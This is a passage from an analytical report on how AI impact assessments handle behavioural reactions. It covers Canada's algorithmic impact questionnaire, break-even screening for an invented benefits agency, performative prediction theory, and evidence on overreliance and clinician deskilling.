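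The Canadian questionnaire mostly asks departments to name reactions, not estimate them, though it collects much of the material for an estimate. Departments record their current performance, how they expect the system to change it, and what would happen if they didn't deploy the system. These answers give a rough baseline and a static estimate. The benefits agency could enter its current error rate of 5% and its expected rate of 3%, but the risk questions wouldn't prompt it to ask how far the 3% depends on reviewers staying alert.

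Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, completed using an older version of the questionnaire, covers a model that sorts requests to recalculate unemployment benefits. The department receives about 300,000 such requests a year. The model predicts whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the department can close the cases where it expects no change. The department answered "No" to the question about major impacts on staff, which added no points to its risk score. That answer may well be right, since the aim was to clear a backlog and ease officers' workload, but the form didn't require a figure or an explanation.

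The same project depends on how many claimants ask about their closed cases, but the form has no question about this. If a claimant asks, officers go ahead with the recalculation. In a made-up example where the model closes 200,000 cases in a year, the department avoids 190,000 recalculations if 5% of those claimants ask, and 140,000 if 30% do. The harm also depends on who asks, because an underpaid claimant who never does may never receive the money. The department identified this kind of error as the worst case but rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", noting that the model identifies unchanged claims at a rate of 90%. It didn't estimate how many people would lose money.

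Elsewhere on the form, the department pasted the same two sentences about reducing the backlog into its answers to six questions, including those on rights, equality and privacy. Departments can answer open questions without much thought, just as they can yes/no questions.

Another problem is that the Government of Canada tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that has never looked into fraud can therefore get the same score as one with good evidence that fraud is unlikely. In effect, the rule counts an unknown reaction as zero, which gives departments a reason not to investigate. The 2025 wording is better for some questions about data, where a department can answer "Unsure" but must explain why.

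The tool's score combines points for things as different as the sensitivity of the data and the permanence of the decision, so it doesn't measure harm, and two projects with equal scores could harm very different numbers of people. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points. A project that scores 90 has 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III, or "high impact". If the same project earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score, which lowers it to 76.5 points, or 45%, and moves the project to Level II.

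European practice relies on categories too. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded researchers that rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale. It uses no numerical scores and doesn't average across rights, so mild effects on some rights can't hide a serious harm to another. But this means a "medium" risk can't be weighed numerically against a benefit such as 20,000 fewer wrong decisions. The method is also optional for organisations that will have to comply with Article 27. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an advisory note for the same researchers, states that it is not official EU guidance.

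The code for general-purpose AI and the Digital Services Act come closest to requiring an estimate of size. Signatories of the code estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, and platforms covered by the Act must consider both. Neither requires numbers, so a company can comply with a reasoned description.

### What developers report

For evidence of what companies actually publish, the broadest study is by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which they presented at a machine learning conference in 2026. They examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model, and 248 sources that appeared after release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties such as academics. The study covers seven dimensions:

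- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance across groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content.

The team scored each report from 0 to 3 on each dimension. A 0 means the developer reported no evaluation, a 1 means a vague mention, a 2 means concrete results with little explanation of the method, and a 3 means enough detail for readers to understand the result in context. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third-party evaluations. The gap probably exaggerates the difference in quality, because the team found third-party sources by searching for evaluations on these topics, whereas a developer that reported nothing received a 0.

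Sensitive content received the most consistent attention, while only 15 of the 186 developers' reports (about 8%) covered the working conditions of data workers and moderators. Reporting on some topics has also declined. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for the four models in the sample from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven from the third quarter of 2025. Different companies released models in those two quarters, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines between successive models from the same company. Meta, for example, reported its bias evaluations in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release.

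Interviews with ten representatives of model developers help explain the pattern. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies avoid reporting their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are, but the fall in environmental reporting fits them. Companies had already shown they could measure this impact, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why they stopped publishing it.

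None of the seven dimensions covers how people or markets react. The team took them from an earlier classification whose second level covers effects on people and society, including trust, inequality, concentration of power and labour. They left that level out because those effects depend on how and where somebody deploys a model, while a developer can control the seven dimensions. Even the labour dimension covers people who help build a model, not those whose work it might replace. The team also excluded evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, so the study leaves out much of the testing for misuse.

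This scope is sensible for a study of developers, who often can't know how a hospital or a benefits agency will use their model. But it means the largest survey of reporting contains no count of how often anyone estimates reactions. If developers leave it to the organisations that deploy their models to estimate reactions, and those organisations' questionnaires require little more than a yes or no, it's possible that nobody will.

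### Whose imagination counts

Assessors can only estimate the reactions they think of. *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI*, by Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, argues that impact assessments reflect the priorities and experience of whoever writes them. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act leave much of the work of identifying risks to technology companies, which may concentrate on the risks that are cheapest for them to address. Experts can also miss harms outside their own lives. These omissions matter especially for general-purpose tools, because much of their impact depends on how people choose to use them.

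Assessors also tend to favour impacts that are easy to count. The law requires them to consider only risks that are already known or reasonably foreseeable, but people often use a technology in ways its makers didn't foresee.

Kieslich and colleagues propose asking a varied group of people, including ordinary users and members of marginalised groups, to write short stories about how a technology might affect life in the future. Participants first learn about the system's capabilities and limitations. Researchers then sort the impacts in the stories into themes and can count how often each one appears.

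This approach is promising for finding reactions. A claimant who has spent months dealing with a benefits office may well predict how people would reword their applications for an AI, when the system's developers would not. The approach is less useful for estimating the size of a reaction. If 40 of 200 writers mention fraud, we learn how readily fraud comes to mind but little about how much of it there will be. The researchers also acknowledge that participants need to be paid, the analysis takes time, and the information participants receive at the start can bias what they write.

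Existing rules encourage consultation but rarely require it. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, part of the AI Act's explanatory text, says only that organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups and independent experts. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, asked the Commission to consult the public on the template and to require assessors to have fundamental rights expertise or get help from people who do. The Commission has since opened its draft to public comment. In the Canadian unemployment benefits case, the department consulted five kinds of internal group, including its legal and privacy staff, but nobody outside the government.

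### The case for a short, fixed questionnaire

Critics can underrate the practical advantages of a short questionnaire. According to the introduction to an older version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, its roughly 80 questions take at least 35 minutes to answer. Collecting the information takes longer, but a small team can still finish the work without hiring an economist. Because every department answers the same questions and publishes the results, outsiders can compare projects and challenge answers that look wrong. A fixed list also prevents a department from quietly dropping an awkward topic, which it could do if it wrote its own assessment.

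Timing is another reason to keep the form simple. Canadian departments first complete it when they begin to design a system, before there are any users to observe, so a precise forecast of how staff will behave would mostly be guesswork. A yes/no answer can still trigger a safeguard at that point. The EU also tries to keep assessments simple. Article 27 lets organisations avoid repeating work by reusing earlier assessments in similar cases and referring to relevant parts of a data protection assessment.

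Detailed requirements also depend on methods that may not exist yet. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards meant to support the AI Act's high-risk rules. The European Parliament reports that they had published one by October 2026. A rule that required every organisation to model the reactions of users, attackers and employers would probably face the same difficulty, and many organisations would copy boilerplate. Reuel and colleagues add that heavier reporting duties could fall hardest on small developers.

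These are good reasons not to demand a full behavioural estimate from everyone, but they don't justify stopping at a yes or no in every case. The Canadian questionnaire already uses follow-up questions for other topics. For example, a department that says its system will create barriers for people with disabilities has to describe those barriers and any measures to remove them. But a department that says its system is a likely target for fraud gets no follow-up question. Asking for a rough range and the evidence behind it would add a few minutes to the form for projects with little risk of fraud, and would require more work only where the department has already identified a problem.

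## Deciding which reactions could change the result

An assessor can name far more reactions than anyone could estimate well, but many will be too small to affect the decision. The assessor can often establish this without forecasting the reaction, by working out how large it would have to be to overturn the result and then judging whether it could get that large.

### Screening with break-even values

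The break-even value of an uncertain quantity is the value at which the assessed benefit falls to zero. Screening takes three steps:

1. List the quantities that the static estimate holds fixed.
2. Find the break-even value of each one, keeping the others at their assumed values.
3. Judge whether a reaction could plausibly push the quantity that far.

In the invented benefits agency, staff working without the AI would make 50,000 wrong decisions a year. The benefit of the AI is therefore

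50,000 − claims × AI error rate × (1 − catch rate),

where the catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that human reviewers correct. With 1,000,000 claims and an AI error rate of 6%, the benefit disappears when 60,000 × (1 − catch rate) = 50,000, which gives a catch rate of 16.7%. If the catch rate stays at 50%, 3% of decisions are wrong, and it would take about 1,667,000 claims to produce 50,000 errors. That is a rise of 67%.

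| Quantity | Assumed value | Break-even value | What could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 50% | 16.7% | Reviewers come to trust the AI |
| Claims a year with the AI | 1,000,000 | About 1,667,000 | People apply more often |
| AI error rate | 6% | 10% | Claimants or fraudsters learn what the AI accepts |
| Staff error rate without the AI | 5% | 3% | Training or a rival product would have improved decisions anyway |

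The figure for claims applies only if the AI causes the extra applications. If they would have come without it, staff would have made more mistakes too, and the AI's benefit would grow with the number of claims.

The third step requires judgement. If the number of claims has never risen by more than 10% in a year, a 67% rise because of new software would be surprising, unless the software also made applying much easier. The agency has less reason to be confident about the catch rate, which it has measured only once, in a test, so it should investigate that first.

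The threshold should sometimes be higher than zero. If the system is worth its price only when it prevents at least 10,000 errors a year, the catch rate must be at least 33.3%. An agency choosing between two systems needs to know when the second would become the better choice, which may happen long before the first becomes harmful.

Screening also covers only the harm or benefit that the formula measures. The formula doesn't include the number of people the agency employs, so no loss of jobs could reduce this benefit to zero. Job losses may still matter a great deal, but the agency would have to assess them with a separate measure.

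The procedure's main weakness is that it tests one quantity at a time. The number of claims, the AI's error rate and the share of errors that reviewers miss multiply together. If claims rise and reviewers also miss a larger share of errors, the two changes together could erase a benefit that neither would erase alone. Before dropping a reaction from the assessment, the agency should recalculate its break-even value using pessimistic figures for the other quantities.

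### Why past behaviour can mislead

Past events, the usual guide to what is plausible, can mislead because patterns in past data partly reflect how people behaved under the old rules. When the rules change, people adjust, and a pattern may disappear just as somebody begins to rely on it. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after the economist Robert Lucas, who explained it in 1976. The usual example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. Older data suggested that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, but once workers and firms expected the inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and the trade-off weakened.

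The agency faces the same problem. Perhaps claimants who described their rent in detail were usually entitled to benefits, because few others took the trouble. If the AI learns to approve detailed descriptions, more people will supply them, and the description will become a worse guide to entitlement. The AI's 6% error rate was measured on claims people wrote for human readers. The 10% limit on past growth in claims also comes from years when applying may have taken more work.

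Lucas wanted economists to build models that derive behaviour from things a policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences. That is sound advice, but such models need their own assumptions, as the Joint Committee on Taxation's analysis of Camp's tax reform showed.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The Lucas critique gives no indication of how large the error will be. A branch of machine learning research tries to estimate the size of the error for predictive models. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls predictions "performative" when they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. For example, if a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it predicts that the borrower is likely to default, the extra cost makes default more likely. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) traces the underlying idea to work on economic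 forecasting in the 1920s.

A model has parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which researchers write together as θ. In ordinary machine learning, developers choose θ to minimise the average error, or loss, on a fixed body of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. They write D(θ) for the distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes that results from deploying the model with parameters θ, and call D the distribution map. The performative risk is a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

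PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ), with each case z drawn from D(θ).

A static estimate would test the new model on the old data. A special case of this framework is strategic classification, in which people change their details to get a better decision.

The framework has two notions of a good model:

- A *stable* model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it produces. If its owner retrains on that data, the result is the same model.
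- An *optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. To find it, the owner has to compare each model on the different data that each would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with biased coins. Each coin has a visible label X, either +1 or −1. The model predicts that the chance of heads is ½ + θX. The actual chance is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the real influence of the label and ε is the strength of the model's influence. The loss is the squared error.

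Before anyone deploys a model, the best choice is θ = μ. A stable model's predictions have to match the chances it creates, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). For the optimal model, the performative risk works out as

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The table sets μ = 0.2 and shows the chance of heads for a coin labelled +1.

| ε | Model | θ | Predicted chance | Actual chance | Average loss |
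|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Static | 0.200 | 70.0% | 72.0% | 0.2020 |
| 0.1 | Stable | 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| 0.1 | Optimal | 0.250 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |
| 0.2 | Static | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.1940 |
| 0.2 | Stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| 0.2 | Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

When ε is 0.1, the static model, which ignores the feedback, has a loss only 1% above the minimum. When ε is 0.2, its loss is almost 6% above the minimum.

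The optimal model also gives the least accurate estimate of the chance of heads when ε is 0.2, predicting 83.3% when the true chance is 76.7%. The exaggeration helps because it pushes the coin further towards heads, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. *Performative Power* (2022) distinguishes this kind of steering, where a firm pushes people towards behaviour that suits its model, from learning, where the firm fits its model to people as they are.

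An assessor using the original data would forecast a loss of 0.21 for the static model. The feedback makes the actual loss lower than that in both cases. If ε were −0.1, so that predictions were partly self-defeating, the loss would be 0.218 and the static forecast would be too low.

### When a static answer is close enough

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. In the coin example with ε = 0.1, retraining on the latest data moves θ from 0.2 to 0.22, then to 0.222, and so on towards the stable value. Perdomo and colleagues proved when this works more generally. Their result depends on three quantities:

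- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move when the model changes. Formally, the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. They measure the distance between distributions by how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data changes.
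- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a large γ means that the loss rises steeply as a model moves away from the best one.

If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most ρ = εβ/γ. With ρ = 0.5, less than a thousandth of the original distance remains after ten rounds. If ρ is 1 or more, retraining can go on changing the model forever.

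A stable model needn't be optimal, but it is close to the optimal model when the feedback is weak. The distance between them is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) concludes that developers don't need to model feedback explicitly if it is small enough. The paper adds that real uses don't always meet this condition, and that a stable model may then be a poor substitute for an optimal one.

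The definition of sensitivity also gives a limit that is closer to what an impact assessment needs. If the old data came from a system with parameters θ₀, the reaction can change the average loss of the new model by at most

*L* × ε × distance between θ and θ₀.

If the loss measures the harm in question and this amount is smaller than the assessed benefit per case, the reaction can't overturn the result, so the static answer is close enough for the decision. An assessor who doesn't know ε can instead solve for its break-even value, where this amount equals the benefit per case.

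Yes/no decisions often break the assumption of gradual change. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. A tiny change in the model can move a student across the cutoff and greatly change that student's prospects. A tiny change could have a similarly large effect on claimants when an agency uses a model to approve or refuse claims.

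With such jumps, a stable model may not exist. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the model's prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Each round of retraining therefore produces the wrong prediction for the next round, and the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 indefinitely.

### Stability under weaker assumptions

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that when feedback is strong enough to push ρ even slightly above 1, finding a single stable model becomes very hard if the owner wants a correspondingly precise answer. In general, the problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player gains by changing strategy alone. The researchers consider a fast general method unlikely.

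Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by using several models. The owner picks one at random each time, and the mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. They proved that a wide class of "no-regret" learning methods leads to such a mixture, whatever the distribution map. A method has no regret if any excess of its average loss over that of the best single model in hindsight shrinks toward zero over time.

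In the alternating example, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest is enough to make the predictions settle close to ½, which also happens to be optimal. But with random selection, two claimants with identical circumstances could get different decisions because the agency happened to use different models, which would be hard to defend. The theorem doesn't address this drawback.

The method can also require many deployments, each with a wait to see how people respond. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen new models a year. Their new method needs roughly *d* × log(1/*a*) deployments, where *d* is the number of parameters and *a* is the distance from perfect stability that the owner will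 accept. With ten parameters and *a* = 0.01, that is about 46, compared with about 10,000 for a standard no-regret method. Both figures ignore constants and smaller factors. They also proved that when the owner wants high accuracy, no method can need far fewer deployments in the worst case.

If ρ is at most 1, the owner can average the parameters of the models in this mixture to get a single stable model. However, the guarantee for mixtures requires a convex loss, one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl. Neural networks generally don't have a convex loss, and a model with billions of parameters would need an impractical number of deployments, so the result is more relevant to a small scoring model than to a chatbot.

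Hardt instead assumes that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. On a video platform, for example, the time people spend watching a video might depend partly on its quality and partly on how prominently the platform displays it. Hardt proved that retraining can settle even when the model's influence is much stronger than quality's, if developers add a large enough penalty for extreme predictions. The predictions then rank videos by quality, though the predicted watch times may be wrong.

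An owner can also use Hardt's analysis to measure feedback after release. In the coin example, the first two rounds of retraining change θ by 0.02 and then 0.002. The ratio of the second change to the first is 0.1, which equals ε. An owner who has seen two updates can therefore calculate the stable model without waiting for retraining to converge. This works only if the strength of the feedback stays constant. If fraudsters are still learning, or the economy changes between updates, the ratio will reflect those changes as well as the model's effect. Real data would also add random noise, which could easily hide a change as small as 0.002.

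### What the theory leaves out

The biggest obstacle for an assessor is that D(θ) is usually unknown before release. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) report that they know of no real dataset that records how a population responds to a range of different models. Researchers mostly take an existing dataset and add an invented reaction. A single deployment would show the response to only one model, and that response may take a long time to develop. Drivers may settle into a new traffic pattern within hours of a change in route recommendations, but loan applicants may take years to adapt.

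A pilot can mislead even after people have adapted. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses models that affect both an app's existing users and its potential users. In the worst case, existing users behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite. An agency that tested its AI only on volunteers could run into this problem.

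Kehrenberg and colleagues describe one way developers can choose a model without knowing the map: make a best guess at it, define a set of similar maps, and pick the model whose worst result across that set is best. An assessor could likewise check whether the benefit holds across a range of possible reactions. The answer still depends on how wide that range is, and the assessor can't determine the right width from the theory when nobody has used the system.

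A stable system is not necessarily good for the people it affects. Stability means only that the owner can't reduce the model's loss by retraining it on the data it produces. Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst cases a stable solution can have the highest performative risk of any solution. Even a low risk may not mean the system is good for people, because the owner chooses what counts as loss. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) shows that accuracy can conflict with social welfare, and that strong feedback can produce several accurate outcomes that differ in how well people fare.

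*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) raises the same concern in medicine. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients who a model predicts will do badly, and those patients do badly because they went without it, the model's record will look excellent.

The benefits agency could make a similar mistake. If people the AI wrongly refuses never apply again, later data will contain fewer of the cases it gets wrong. The AI's measured error rate could fall, and retraining might not change the model, while more eligible people go without money. To detect this harm, the agency would have to count eligible people who receive nothing, including those who no longer apply.

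## Estimating how users and staff change their behaviour

The benefits agency was least sure of its catch rate, which could fall if reviewers check less or lose some of their skill at checking. It also has to estimate how many more claims people will make, and how far claimants and reviewers will learn to get better results from the AI. The agency needs different data to detect each response, and some take much longer to appear than others.

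| Response | Data that would reveal it | Rough time needed |
|---|---|---|
| More use | Claims per 1,000 residents in offices with and without the AI, separating first-time from repeat claimants | Weeks for the first signs, a year or more for habits to settle |
| Less checking | Share of known AI errors that reviewers correct, measured every month | Weeks to months |
| Loss of skill | Accuracy of the same staff on cases they decide without AI | Months for experienced staff, years for trainees |
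| Learning | Results of the same people on similar tasks as they gain experience | Months |

### More use because it is easier

Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, reviewed 27 articles and identified a lack of friction as one of four recurring problems. Interfaces that take no effort to use can encourage people to act on impulse. The review deliberately left out benefits, which matter here because a simpler claim form may attract careless applications but may also reach eligible people who gave up on the old one.

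Early use is a poor guide to later use. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) argues from behavioural science that people start with low-stakes tasks such as drafting emails, form a habit, and then move on to more serious decisions without adding oversight. The report doesn't measure how long each step takes.

To measure the extra use, the agency has to know how many claims it would have received anyway. A before-and-after comparison can be badly wrong because demand varies with the time of year. In its June report on how people use its model Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that tax-related conversations in the US were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

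Offices still waiting for the AI provide a better comparison. Suppose claims rise by 26% in offices with the AI and by 5% in offices without it. The 5% rise reflects the season and the economy, so the AI itself raised claims by 20% (1.26 ÷ 1.05 = 1.20).

The additional claims may also differ from the old ones. For example, personal use grew from 35% to 42% of conversations in Claude's chat product between November 2025 and February 2026, which Anthropic (2026) attributes partly to an influx of casual users. The agency should therefore measure the AI's error rate separately for people who have never claimed before.

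### Less checking

Overreliance means accepting an AI's output without checking it enough. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes clinicians who abandoned a correct judgement after an AI gave them wrong advice. The Behavioural Insights Team notes that some users instead reject good advice because it comes from an algorithm. It also cites radiology trainees who became more accurate with AI and overruled its mistakes. An assessor therefore can't assume that vigilance will fall, let alone by how much.

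Experiments on reliance usually test people soon after they use the AI. The Behavioural Insights Team summarises experiments with more than 1,000 participants, in which some people received direct answers from a language model, others received coaching from one, and a control group worked alone. The models improved creative work in the short term, but people's unaided performance sometimes dipped afterwards. These results show that behaviour can start to change quickly, but they can't show how an employee will behave after a year of daily use.

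How much staff check depends on their workload as well as their trust in the system, so greater use could lead to less checking. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that reading everything their AI agents produce would take even the company's non-technical staff half of their working week. Few employers use AI as heavily as Anthropic, but the benefits agency could face a milder version of the problem. If claims rise by 20% and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers will have about 17% less time for each claim.

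The agency can measure reviewers' vigilance by taking old claims with known answers, attaching wrong proposals to them, and mixing them into the reviewers' normal work. Counting how often reviewers change the AI's proposals wouldn't work, because that number would fall if reviewers became careless but also if the AI improved. With 100 planted errors a month, the margin of error on a catch rate near 50% is about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall to 30% but not a fall to 45%. Reviewers who know about the planted claims may check more carefully than usual, so the measured catch rate could be too high.

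Alternatively, independent staff could re-decide a random sample of claims. If the AI's error rate were 6%, they would have to review about 1,700 claims to find 100 errors.

### Loss of skill

Staff who use AI every day may get worse at working without it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this deskilling and distinguishes it from never-skilling, where trainees fail to develop an ability because the AI does the work that would have taught them. An agency could look for deskilling within months, but it would have to follow new recruits through their training to detect never-skilling.

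The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. The AI highlights possible polyps on the doctor's screen, and the clinics used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

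Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one cancer or adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of 795 procedures. After it was introduced, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 procedures performed without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline. But the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, at about 0.06 per procedure. The two clinics with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls,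 which could be partly because their results before AI was introduced were unusually good.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested whether AI use affects doctors' performance after they stop using it. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

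| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from its starting results. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain, from 31.9% to 36.3%, almost disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients.

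The two studies are compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, but their trial was too small to rule out a lasting loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. Among the inexperienced doctors, three performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

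Other studies suggest that using AI can preserve or even improve skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later got better results without it than doctors with conventional training. That study used past records from only six doctors. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady, and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. Doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, so the AI may not have caused the improvement.

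The evidence for deskilling is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it in only one study, the Polish one. An assessor should treat deskilling as plausible and measure it, without assuming that it will happen or last.

A lasting loss of skill would also affect the benefits agency's baseline. Its staff make mistakes on 5% of claims without AI. If a few years of AI use raised that rate to 6%, switching the system off wouldn't be enough to bring it back down.

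### Learning to get better results

Experienced users seem to get more out of AI. In a sample from one week in February 2026, Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced group's conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap was 3 points between people doing the same narrowly defined task, and 4 points after also controlling for the model, the type of use and the country. Anthropic used Claude to judge whether each conversation had succeeded.

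These figures may overstate how much people learn, because the sample excludes anyone who had given up on Claude. Suppose 100 people sign up, and half succeed 80% of the time and half 60% of the time, for an average of 70%. If half of the less successful group then leaves, the average rises by about 3 points, to 73.3%, although nobody has learned anything. Early adopters may also have been more skilled from the start, as Anthropic acknowledges.

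Following the same people over time avoids this problem. Wilmers and colleagues did so at Anthropic and found that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. But the tools were improving too, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of learning. The agency could separate the two by giving a random half of its reviewers access to the AI three months early, then testing everyone on the same claims with the same version of the AI.

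Asking people whether they have learned is easier than measuring it, but less reliable. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 68% said they learn more with AI, and those who delegated heavily were about as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic cautions that people can lose skills while reporting that they learn more.

### How delegation has changed

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, is one of the few public records of AI use over time. It separates automated use, where people hand over a task, from collaborative use, where they work on it with the model. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has a financial interest in the results.

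eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that the share of conversations in which users handed over a task with minimal input rose from 27% in late 2024 to 39% in August 2025. Automated use overtook collaborative use for the first time. By November 2025, collaboration was ahead again, with 52% of conversations against 45%, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. PPC Land puts the collaborative share at 53% in February 2026. (The 45% can't be compared directly with the earlier 39%, because it also includes conversations in which users asked for corrections.)

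An assessor who extended the trend in August 2025 would have expected automated use to stay ahead, and would have been wrong within three months. But these later figures cover only Claude's chat product, and much coding work was moving to other products. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that people delegate more in Claude Code, its coding tool, even for the same kind of task. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. The share of collaborative chats could therefore hold steady while people delegate more overall.

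Delegation is also different from overreliance, because someone may hand over a whole task and then check the result carefully. Usage records don't show any checking done after the conversation ends. The agency's own logs would have the same gap, which is another reason to plant errors.

### Replays, trials and rollouts

The easiest way to test a new system is to run it on old cases or conversations. This exposes nobody to harm and lets an assessor compare two systems on identical material, but it holds people's behaviour fixed. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that a fixed test set doesn't respond when the system changes. In a long conversation, each of the user's later messages was also a reply to the old system, so if the new one gives a different first answer, the rest of the conversation may no longer make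 sense.

A trial with real users can capture their reactions, but only those that appear before it ends. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the agency's catch rate will eventually fall from 50% to 30%, and that the remaining gap halves every six months. After *t* months, it is

30% + 20% × (½)^(*t*/6).

At the end of a three-month trial, the catch rate would be 44%. If the number of claims hadn't changed, the agency would expect the AI to prevent about 16,500 wrong decisions a year, but the eventual figure would be 8,000. A larger trial of the same length would measure the 44% more precisely, but the agency still couldn't tell whether the rate would settle there or keep falling.

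Short trials can also miss benefits. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. A trial that leaves jobs unchanged would miss those gains.

The comparison group matters as much as the length of the trial. In the Polish clinics, doctors found a cancer or adenoma in 25.3% of procedures with AI and 22.4% of those without it over the same three months, an apparent gain of about 3 percentage points. But the rate with AI was about 3 points lower than the 28.4% recorded before its introduction, although that difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. If using AI made the doctors worse at working without it, their results without it no longer show how they would have performed had AI never been introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that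 the same problem may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in earlier randomised trials.

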